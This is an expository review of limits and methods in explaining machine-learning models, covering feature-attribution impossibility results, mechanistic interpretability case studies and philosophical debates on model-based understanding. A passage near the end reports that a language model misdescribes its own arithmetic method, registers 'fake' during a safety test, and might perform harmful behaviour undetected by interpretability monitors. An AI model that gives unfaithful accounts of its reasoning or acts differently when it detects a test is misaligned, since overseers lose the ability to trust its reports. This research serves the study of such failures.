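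This makes one part of Rudin's dilemma precise, since an explanation that matches the model on every input can't be simpler than the model. But a simpler explanation may be wrong about only one input. Suppose a bank asks 30 yes–no questions and approves anyone with at least 15 yeses, except people who give one particular set of answers. The explanation "at least 15 yeses" is simpler than the model and is wrong about only one of more than a billion possible sets of answers.

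Most functions, though, have no simple explanation. Ten yes–no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign each set a yes or a no. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one function in about 17 million has a program that short. Nearly all the functions take about as much space to describe as a list of their 1,024 outputs. Allowing errors doesn't help much. With 20 questions, matching even three-quarters of a function's outputs almost always takes a program of at least 190,000 bits, about the length of a 4,000-word essay.

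However, nobody could learn such a function from examples either, because its outputs follow no pattern and the recorded answers are no guide to the missing ones. If h predicts well on held-out cases, this is evidence that f has a pattern that can be described in less space than a list of every output, and so that f is less complex than a typical function. The description may still be much too long for a person to follow.

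A short program may also be useless as an explanation. For example, if a chess network learned only by playing against itself, a program containing the rules of chess, the training code and the random seed could recreate its weights. The program might be much smaller than the weights, but nobody could understand the network's play by reading it.

No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can't use it to prove that a particular large network has no short description, except in special cases. Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

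Rao also argues that smooth functions become exponentially harder to explain as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. One could divide the input space into cells and give a single output for each cell. Five cells are enough for one input, but ten inputs would take 16¹⁰ cells, or more than a trillion. That many cells are enough for every such function, but many functions can be described with far less. A linear function of ten inputs, for example, takes only eleven numbers.

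### Complexity of the outputs

The quick argument needed f to be complex, and only assumed that nobody knew a rule for it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, state the missing condition. They define the complexity of an output y, given an input x, as the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Apart from comparatively small terms, they prove that

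average surprise + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

The surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right output. A model that predicts well has a low average surprise. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for any input.

The inequality holds because someone with such an explanation can calculate p, and can therefore encode the right output in about log₂(1/p) bits. The explanation and the encoded output together make a program that produces y from x, so their total length can't be less than the complexity of y. For example, if the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and log₂(1/p) averages 4,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation must be at least about 6,000 bits long.

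The result matters most for systems that produce long texts or images. A program can always print an output in full, so an output's complexity is never much more than its length. For a single yes or no from a bank, the inequality therefore requires almost nothing of the explanation. (It becomes stronger if one treats the answers to thousands of applications as one long output.)

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for their purpose. Their inequality doesn't restrict explanations of this kind, which include nearly everything that LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce.

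### What a person learns from one explanation

Günther and colleagues study these partial explanations. They conjecture that if every prediction a model makes has a useful explanation, the model must already be simple. To prove a version of this, they needed to define "useful".

They begin with the set of functions that a person thinks h might be. Learning the prediction for one case rules out every function that gives a different output there. The explanation may then rule out more. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the functions that remain have a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

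R = E[ max over h′ of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h′(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, and h′ is any function in the set, with outputs between −1 and 1. For each series of tosses, we find the function that matches it best, and R is the average of these best matches. R is 1 if the set always contains a perfect match. It is 0 if the set contains only one function, because a fixed function matches random labels only by chance.

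Suppose a person knows how a bank's model treats every kind of applicant except 100, 110 and 111, where the digits show whether the applicant has a job, savings and a repaid loan, and 1 means yes. Eight functions remain possible. Every outcome of three coin flips matches one of them, so R is 1 for these three applicants. If the person then learns that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection, only three functions remain, and R falls to 0.5.

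The explanation "the bank rejected you because the model's output was a rejection" is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. Other explanations rule out a few of the functions the model might be computing but are still uninformative. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A person who learns that the gradient is zero for one applicant can rule out only the trees with a split exactly at that applicant.

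### A value and a slope at one point

Gradients are also uninformative if h could be any differentiable function. For a car of 3,000 pounds, the small network from earlier predicts 20 mpg, with a slope of −5 mpg per thousand pounds. The following function, with x again in thousands of pounds, has the same value and slope at that weight:

20 − 5(x − 3) + 10[1 − cos(1000π(x − 3))]

Two functions that predict a car's mpg from its weight can have the same value and slope at 3,000 pounds, even if only one of them predicts 40 mpg for a car that is one pound heavier. A person who knows only the value and slope at 3,000 pounds can't tell which of the two functions they have.

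The proof uses the same idea. Take any function that has the right value at the case being explained and fits the random labels at n other points. With probability 1, none of those points is exactly at the case, so a small region around the case contains none of them. Bending the function inside that region can give it the required slope without changing its output at the n points. Functions with the right slope can therefore fit random labels just as well as functions without it, so R stays the same.

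Fixing this requires a limit on how quickly the slope of h can change, as well as on how steep h can be. If the slope can change by at most 2 for every thousand pounds, a car of 3,500 pounds must get between 17.25 and 17.75 mpg, so the slope at 3,000 pounds is now useful. The small network does not satisfy any such limit, because its slope jumps at 4,000 pounds.

SHAP has the same problem, but it is less obvious because SHAP's scores depend on outputs across much of the input space. Suppose a bank's model uses only age in days and exact income. The interventional scores for one applicant depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for imaginary people with exactly the same age or income. Other real applicants will almost never match on either. A deep enough decision tree could therefore assign any outputs to any number of them without changing this applicant's scores.

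Even for additive models built from deep trees, where interventional SHAP gives the exact contribution of each input, people can't use one person's scores to work out how the model treats anybody else.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are rules such as "if an applicant has a job and savings, the model approves them 99% of the time".

| Explanation | Uninformative if h could be | Informative if |
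|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope has a limited size and changes at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |

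### Explanations that cover a region

An explanation can also be informative about a very complex model if it holds for a whole region of cases, as an anchor without exceptions does. If the model approves every applicant who has a job and savings, a person who knows this rule knows what the model does for all of them, however complicated it is elsewhere. An anchor that holds 99% of the time is much weaker, because the person doesn't know where the exceptions are.

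The nearest counterfactual gives a similar guarantee, since every closer case must get the same decision. Gradients become informative about steep but bounded functions if the developer states a radius around the case and a limit on how much the gradient varies within it. Someone then has to verify the guarantee, which may be difficult for a large network.

These results depend heavily on what a person already knows about the model. Training doesn't produce arbitrary differentiable functions, and a network may be much smoother than the worst case. But people can't assume that it is, because ordinary image classifiers often give a different answer after a barely visible change to the picture. However, Günther and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained accurate classifiers with low curvature.

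The definition also addresses only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. If the limit on how fast the slope changes is enormous, a gradient counts as informative but reveals almost nothing in practice. The definition also concerns what a person can infer about other cases, while a rejected applicant may want to know only about their own. Günther and colleagues reply that these methods calculate their explanations by running the model on other inputs, so one should judge the methods by what they reveal about the model's behaviour on those inputs.

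### Questions that scores can't answer

People often use feature scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, in an additive model, each input's score depends only on that input's part of the model.

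The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose two credit models use only income, and both have an average output of 0.5. Each gives 0.8 to an applicant who earns 40,000 a year. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.3 in both models, because that is the difference between the applicant's output and the average. But one model might give 0.9 to someone who earns 45,000, while the other gives 0.3. The applicant can't tell from the score whether a pay rise would raise or lower the output.

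Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any moderately rich set of models, strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm are needed to conclude that using these methods is better than random guessing at such questions. The same applies when people use the scores to advise applicants on how to get a different decision, or to check whether a model relies on a misleading feature. Even for very simple models, the methods give wrong answers with significant probability.

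The theorem doesn't prevent people from answering the question in other ways. For example, anyone who can run the credit model can enter an income of 45,000 and look at the output. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients do give the effect of a sufficiently small change.

Explanations can also fail when the model isn't complex. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each input separately can fail on extremely simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and that scoring groups of inputs can succeed in those cases. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on ranking correlated inputs.

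Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find in *Regional Explanations* that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably identify which features matter locally, even when the inputs are independent and the calculations are exact. For example, suppose a bank's model approves employees who have a high salary and self-employed applicants who have savings. Half of the applicants are employees, half have a high salary and half have savings, all independently. For an employee with both a high salary and savings, the interventional Shapley scores are 0.375 for salary, 0 for employment status and 0.125 for savings, even though the model ignores savings for employees.

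Savings get some credit, although the model never uses them for employees. Employment status gets none, although it determines which of the other two inputs the model uses. An employee who took the score for savings as advice and saved more would gain nothing. One could still defend that score because savings would have mattered if the applicant had been self-employed.

Such misunderstandings matter more when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on post hoc methods in these situations. The theorems suggest that scores alone, even from an honest bank, would do little to fulfil the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

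## Explaining a network by its internal mechanism

A feature score relates an input to an output but leaves out the steps between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by those steps. They look for variables that the network computes internally and work out how it combines them. They then change those variables during a run to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

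### Finding variables and changing them

Network A, one of the two tiny networks for the staircase light, illustrates the main ideas. Its first unit counts the switches that are up, its second is 1 if both are up and 0 otherwise, and its output is the first unit minus twice the second. The second unit's activation, the number it produces on a particular input, represents the variable "both up". Researchers call such a variable a feature. In a large network, single units often respond to several unrelated things, so a feature is usually a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units.

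A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a chosen feature from a network's activations. It can succeed even if the network doesn't use the feature. Suppose network A had a third unit that copied the first switch and had an output weight of zero. A probe could read the switch's position perfectly from that unit, although the unit would have no effect on the prediction.

Researchers can test for such an effect with activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace an activation with the value it has on another input, and let the rest of the calculation continue. With both switches up, network A's units are 2 and 1 and its output is 0, meaning off. With only one switch up, the second unit is 0. Replacing the 1 with that 0 changes the output to 2, which means on if any output above 0.5 counts as on. This fits the account "on if at least one switch is up, unless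 both are".

However, no setting of the switches gives the two units the values 2 and 0, so the test puts the network in a state that never occurs in use. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions may activate dormant pathways and so suggest a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

A circuit is a part of the network that contains a path from the inputs to the output. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the outputs stay the same.

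### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these ideas to explain a whole network that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with one layer and over 200,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

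They found that the network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It compares the result with each possible answer c, using
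cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results to get a score for each c.

The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 50 + 80 with k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, and a wrong answer, 9, scores 0.998. When the scores for all five values are added with equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 9 scores only 1.4.

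Several kinds of evidence support this account. The matrix that converts the last layer of units into scores for the answers consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each k. When Nanda and colleagues measured the activations along the ten matching directions, the predicted sines and cosines of w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula from step 4, which has five fitted numbers, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it.

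The account also explained the network's delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking. The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. The team tracked the five frequencies and found that the rotation method had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. For most of that time, the test scores didn't show this progress. They jumped when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised part.

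The network therefore has a short description despite its many parameters. But the researchers already knew f and only had to discover how the network computed it. If nobody could write the function down, they would not know in advance what the internal variables were supposed to compute together.

### Other ways to add

Some other networks use similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which networks learned a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task when the training settings were changed.

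One alternative is to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so a network can determine the sum from the line. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to identify. Adding the angles avoids this problem. Two networks could get every answer right while one adds angles and the other averages points, so confirming an algorithm in one network is weak evidence that another network uses it.

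*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* still argues that one abstract algorithm covers the known variants. Rotating and averaging both place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the explanation should include.

### Counting the explanations of one network

A single network can also have several explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned the staircase rule, "exactly one switch is up".

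The team searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that gave the right output in every case after they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the labels fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 ways per circuit. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

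They repeated the searches on networks of different sizes that had learned various logic gates:

| Search | Staircase network | Median, 2 units per hidden layer | Median, 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation under the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second.

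Combining the two earlier staircase networks shows how this can happen. Network A computes "at least one switch up, but not both", while network B computes "only the first up, or only the second". Suppose we put them side by side, average their outputs, and count anything above 0.25 as on. If we remove either network's units, the other's still give the right answer in all four cases. The combined network therefore contains two perfect circuits that use different algorithms.

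One could object that neither circuit is the whole explanation, because the network uses both. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria along these lines, which would require researchers to account for everything they leave out. These criteria would exclude both circuits here, since removing either half lowers the output for "on" from 1 to 0.5. Choosing the simplest explanation helps less. In their experiments it never narrowed the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

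Two switches have only four settings, so many explanations can easily fit. The account of modular addition was tested much more strictly, because it had to match 12,769 pairs as well as the pattern of the weights. Networks that learned several gates at once also had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. The problem also occurs outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

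Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. The lack of a unique explanation matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses, because these tests cannot always identify it.

### Mapping a network to an algorithm

The second search relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To find the corresponding change, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace variables in the algorithm with the values they take on other inputs, make the corresponding changes in the network, and measure how often the two outputs agree.

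The result depends heavily on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, every neural network can be mapped to every algorithm if any map is allowed. We would then learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

For example, a layer that only copies the two switches has a different pair of activations for each of their four settings, so a lookup table can translate the activations into "exactly one up". The table, not the layer, computes this variable. A flexible enough map can do the same for any layer that keeps different inputs distinct.

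Most researchers allow only linear maps. This rules out the example above, because no weighted sum of the two switches separates the "exactly one up" settings from the others. The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that without it, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

The assumption has some support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a non-linear variable with a causal role in a large pretrained language model. (Linear variables can have more than one dimension, as the positions on the circle do.) But most researchers have searched with linear tools, which are likely to miss non-linear variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store those sequences non-linearly.

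### Features and random seeds

A language model has no obvious list of variables to look for. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a list from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations h of a layer as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where each d is a direction and each a is the strength of that direction on the current input. There are usually far more directions than units in the layer, but training keeps almost all of the strengths at zero for any one input. People then label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. A direction that is active mainly on passages about bridges, for example, might get the label "bridge".

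If these directions were the model's own variables, we would hope to find the same ones each time we trained an autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, autoencoders with 131,000 directions shared only 30% of them. The overlap varied with the type of autoencoder, and the type they call state of the art was among the less stable. They recommend treating the directions as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

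Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable directions carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. Each unstable direction has little effect, and most of them respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Unstable directions are not just noise, though, because different autoencoders can divide the same small region of the activations differently. Similarly, two people might describe positions in the same field, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west.

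Keeping only the directions that recur across seeds is therefore a sensible precaution. But recurrence doesn't show that the model uses them, because autoencoders trained in the same way may make the same mistakes. Researchers still need to test that by intervening on the model.

### What language models say about their own reasoning

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared such an explanation with the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which together gave 95. But when asked for its method, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school.

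This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, while training shaped its method of adding separately. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare such mismatches to the experiment in which people justified choosing a face they had turned down. A language model's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it got its answer. The comparison assumes that the researchers' account of the internal steps is right, which is harder to establish for a large model than for the modular addition network.

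Models' reports sometimes reflect their internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They found "soccer" in the model's activations just before it answered. When they replaced it with "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

They found the word with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would alter the activations of the final layer, at the same and later positions in the text, and average this over a thousand texts:

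J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

The lens can also find words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the Sonnet and Opus models.

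The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared exchanging the intermediate word with exchanging the answer. Exchanging the word worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found this evidence convincing overall. But when his team repeated the test on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two exchanges were about equally effective for some prompts.

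Some calculations don't pass through these words. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no character count appeared in the lens. Changing the directions for the numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the count appeared, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65. Models can therefore use information that becomes reportable only when a question requires it. This may be part of why the explanation of 36 + 59 was wrong, although Dehaene and Naccache say the evidence for such a gap between using information and being able to report it is still limited.

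### Claims and disclaimers in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They note that the lens can identify only concepts that are a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and that some of its results make no sense to a reader. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together also doesn't show how the model relates them, and the researchers don't know what causes a concept to appear there.

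Nanda distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the lens in the first group. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that aren't in the network. For modular addition, his team had found both the variables and the steps that combine them. The swaps in Claude show that "spider" affects the answer, but not how the model gets from webs to "spider" or from "spider" to eight.

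Many researchers hope to use such methods to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during a model's safety test, even if its output didn't mention the test. But they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because a model might perform a well-practised harmful behaviour automatically, just as it breaks lines without a count appearing in the lens. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

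## Whether explaining the model explains the phenomenon

Researchers often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world with a model. Tests of explanations, such as randomising a network's weights or patching its activations, concern only the model. Even if a model predicts perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the explanation may not describe the phenomenon.

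Oh and Jin argue that this doesn't follow. In terms of the model h and its explanation g, their argument is:

1. Reliability compares the outputs of h with what happens in the world.
2. Faithfulness compares g with h.
3. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. So h and g can pass both tests even if the phenomenon works differently from h.

The conclusion concerns causes and mechanisms. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify people in believing its predictions.

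### Two models of one light

The staircase light shows how this can happen, because anyone can open the wall and check the wiring. In a common arrangement, two wires run between the switches. One carries current when only the first switch is up, and the other when only the second is up. The two small networks both predict the light without error. Network B has one unit for each of these conditions, while network A counts the switches that are up and subtracts two if both are. A researcher could describe either network perfectly.

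But the two descriptions imply different things about the light. If an electrician cuts one wire, the light still comes on in one of the two switch settings that normally turn it on. Removing either unit from network B changes its predictions in the same way. Removing the first unit from network A makes it predict that the light is never on, and removing the second makes it predict that the light is on whenever any switch is up. A researcher who assumed that the light worked like the network they had trained would be wrong with network A and right only by luck with network B, because both networks have the same perfect scores.

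### Testing in more places

Models are rarely perfect, so further tests can expose some mismatches between a model and the phenomenon. The chest X-ray networks that relied on markers in the images did much worse on images from new hospitals. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image also changed the networks' output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. This confirmed what the saliency maps had indicated, that the networks used the markers. But the maps highlighted markers and cloudy lungs in the same way. To tell which was spurious, people had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

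Oh and Jin then consider a feature that more data would not expose. Suppose hospitals everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on position and a network that relies on signs of the disease would make the same predictions for every patient anyone could collect. Adding another hospital would either break the correlation, which would reveal the problem, or leave the two networks' predictions identical. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to tell the networks apart. Researchers could produce such a case by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way, but they would first have to suspect that position mattered.

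A faithful explanation could give them that suspicion. If it showed that the network relied on position, a radiologist would know that position is not a symptom. The explanation provides a fact about the model, which is useful because of what the radiologist knows about the world.

Designers could instead build the known causes into the model, so that it can reach a diagnosis only through the condition of the lungs. Oh and Jin agree that an explanation of such a model could describe the real structure, but they point out that the designers put it there. The constraint also fixes only the main steps, and the network may carry out each step in a way that does not correspond to anything in the body.

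### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way a phenomenon could arise, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the way it does arise. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, where a coin of either kind moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are the same kind. The board ends up segregated, so mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. Showing that they did so in an actual city requires evidence about why people moved.

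Oh and Jin apply the distinction to explanations of learned models. On the strong reading, if a reliable model relies on some feature, the phenomenon depends on it too, which is a how-actually claim. They argue that reliability and faithfulness alone cannot establish this. They defend the weak reading, on which the explanation only suggests a hypothesis, but add that even a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model. An explanation of the chest X-ray networks lists both lung opacity and image markers, and only background knowledge makes lung opacity the better candidate.

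The argument is convincing, though it rejects a claim that few scientists would make in full. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist with an accurate network and a faithful list of important features would still consult the literature and run experiments before publishing a claim about a mechanism. They do not settle what counts as good corroboration, which is the harder problem in practice.

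### Opacity or missing evidence

If understanding a phenomenon depends so much on outside evidence, perhaps people don't need to understand the model very well. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a neural network is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Someone using a climate model that calculates factorials doesn't need to know which of two standard procedures the computer uses to calculate them. Sullivan thinks much of a network's opacity is equally harmless, as long as people know in broad terms what the network does.

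She supports this by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of melanoma, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its training images showed mainly white skin, so this applies only to some patients.)

The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was about 15% more accurate than competing methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of having the disease. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan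 thinks researchers can use the network to find correlations worth investigating but can't yet use it to explain why people develop these diseases.

The third network, by Wang and Kosinski, predicted from dating-site photographs which of two people was gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this accuracy as support for a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also used grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network, despite its impressive accuracy, explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

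The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree with Sullivan about opacity. They argue that the three cases show that evidence for the link matters, but not that understanding the network is unimportant. They also reject the comparison with factorials. A programmer who treats the factorial procedure as a black box still knows exactly which function it computes, but nobody knows this about an image classifier. Even for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and people have seen the classifier's output for only a tiny fraction of them.

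Räz and Beisbart also argue that link uncertainty and opacity aren't independent, because researchers who don't know which features a network uses can't tell whether it succeeds for the wrong reasons. Sullivan's own example supports this, since the objection to the hormone theory depends partly on knowing that the network used grooming.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), a reply to other critics, Sullivan accepts that the importance of different features can matter for reducing link uncertainty. How much people need to know about the model then depends on the case. She also says that networks indicate hypotheses that further research must justify, and don't themselves support causal claims. Räz and Beisbart think this is too little to count as explaining a phenomenon, though they accept that finding correlations can give people a weaker kind of understanding. Much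 of the remaining disagreement is over what to call understanding. Both sides would want the developers of Deep Patient to look for more evidence.

### Learning about the data distribution

A model can support some conclusions about the world without any match between its parts and the phenomenon. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from what an ideal model would compute. If the loss is squared error, the best possible prediction for an input x is the average outcome among all cases with that input:

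m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

A good learned model h approximates m, so it can give approximate answers to questions that m would answer exactly.

Their example concerns grades in Portuguese schools, which run from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how students' maths grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. She fits a straight line, in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in maths. She then trains a neural network that also uses age, parents' education and other attributes. The network's average squared error on test data is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, but no single weight in it measures the relationship she is interested in. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend five steps:

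1. State the question as a quantity. Here it is the average maths grade among students with a given grade in Portuguese.
2. Check that the ideal model would determine this quantity, perhaps with some further knowledge. It would if the researcher also knew how the other attributes vary among students with that grade.
3. Define the calculation that leads from the model to the answer. Here it is the average of the model's predictions over those students.
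4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Work out how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose three-quarters of the students with a 12 in Portuguese have never failed a course, and the network predicts 11 in maths for them and 7 for the rest. The estimate for a Portuguese grade of 12 is then 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 7 = 10.

In the actual data, the maths grade rose clearly with the Portuguese grade only for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Outside that range there were few students and the margins of error were wide. Most of the uncertainty came from the network, because retraining it on different samples gave different curves. The margins also depend on the untestable assumption that training would find the ideal model on average over many data sets.

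The calculation averages over students whose Portuguese grade is 12. Giving every student in the data a 12 while leaving their other attributes unchanged would be a mistake, because it could create unrealistic students. Observational Shapley values correspond to the first method and interventional ones to the second. Freiesleben and colleagues think unrealistic cases are acceptable for auditing a model but not for learning about the world, and their view largely agrees with that of Chen's team.

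A researcher with plenty of recorded maths grades could also average them directly, without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. They recommend their method when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or won't be known until later.

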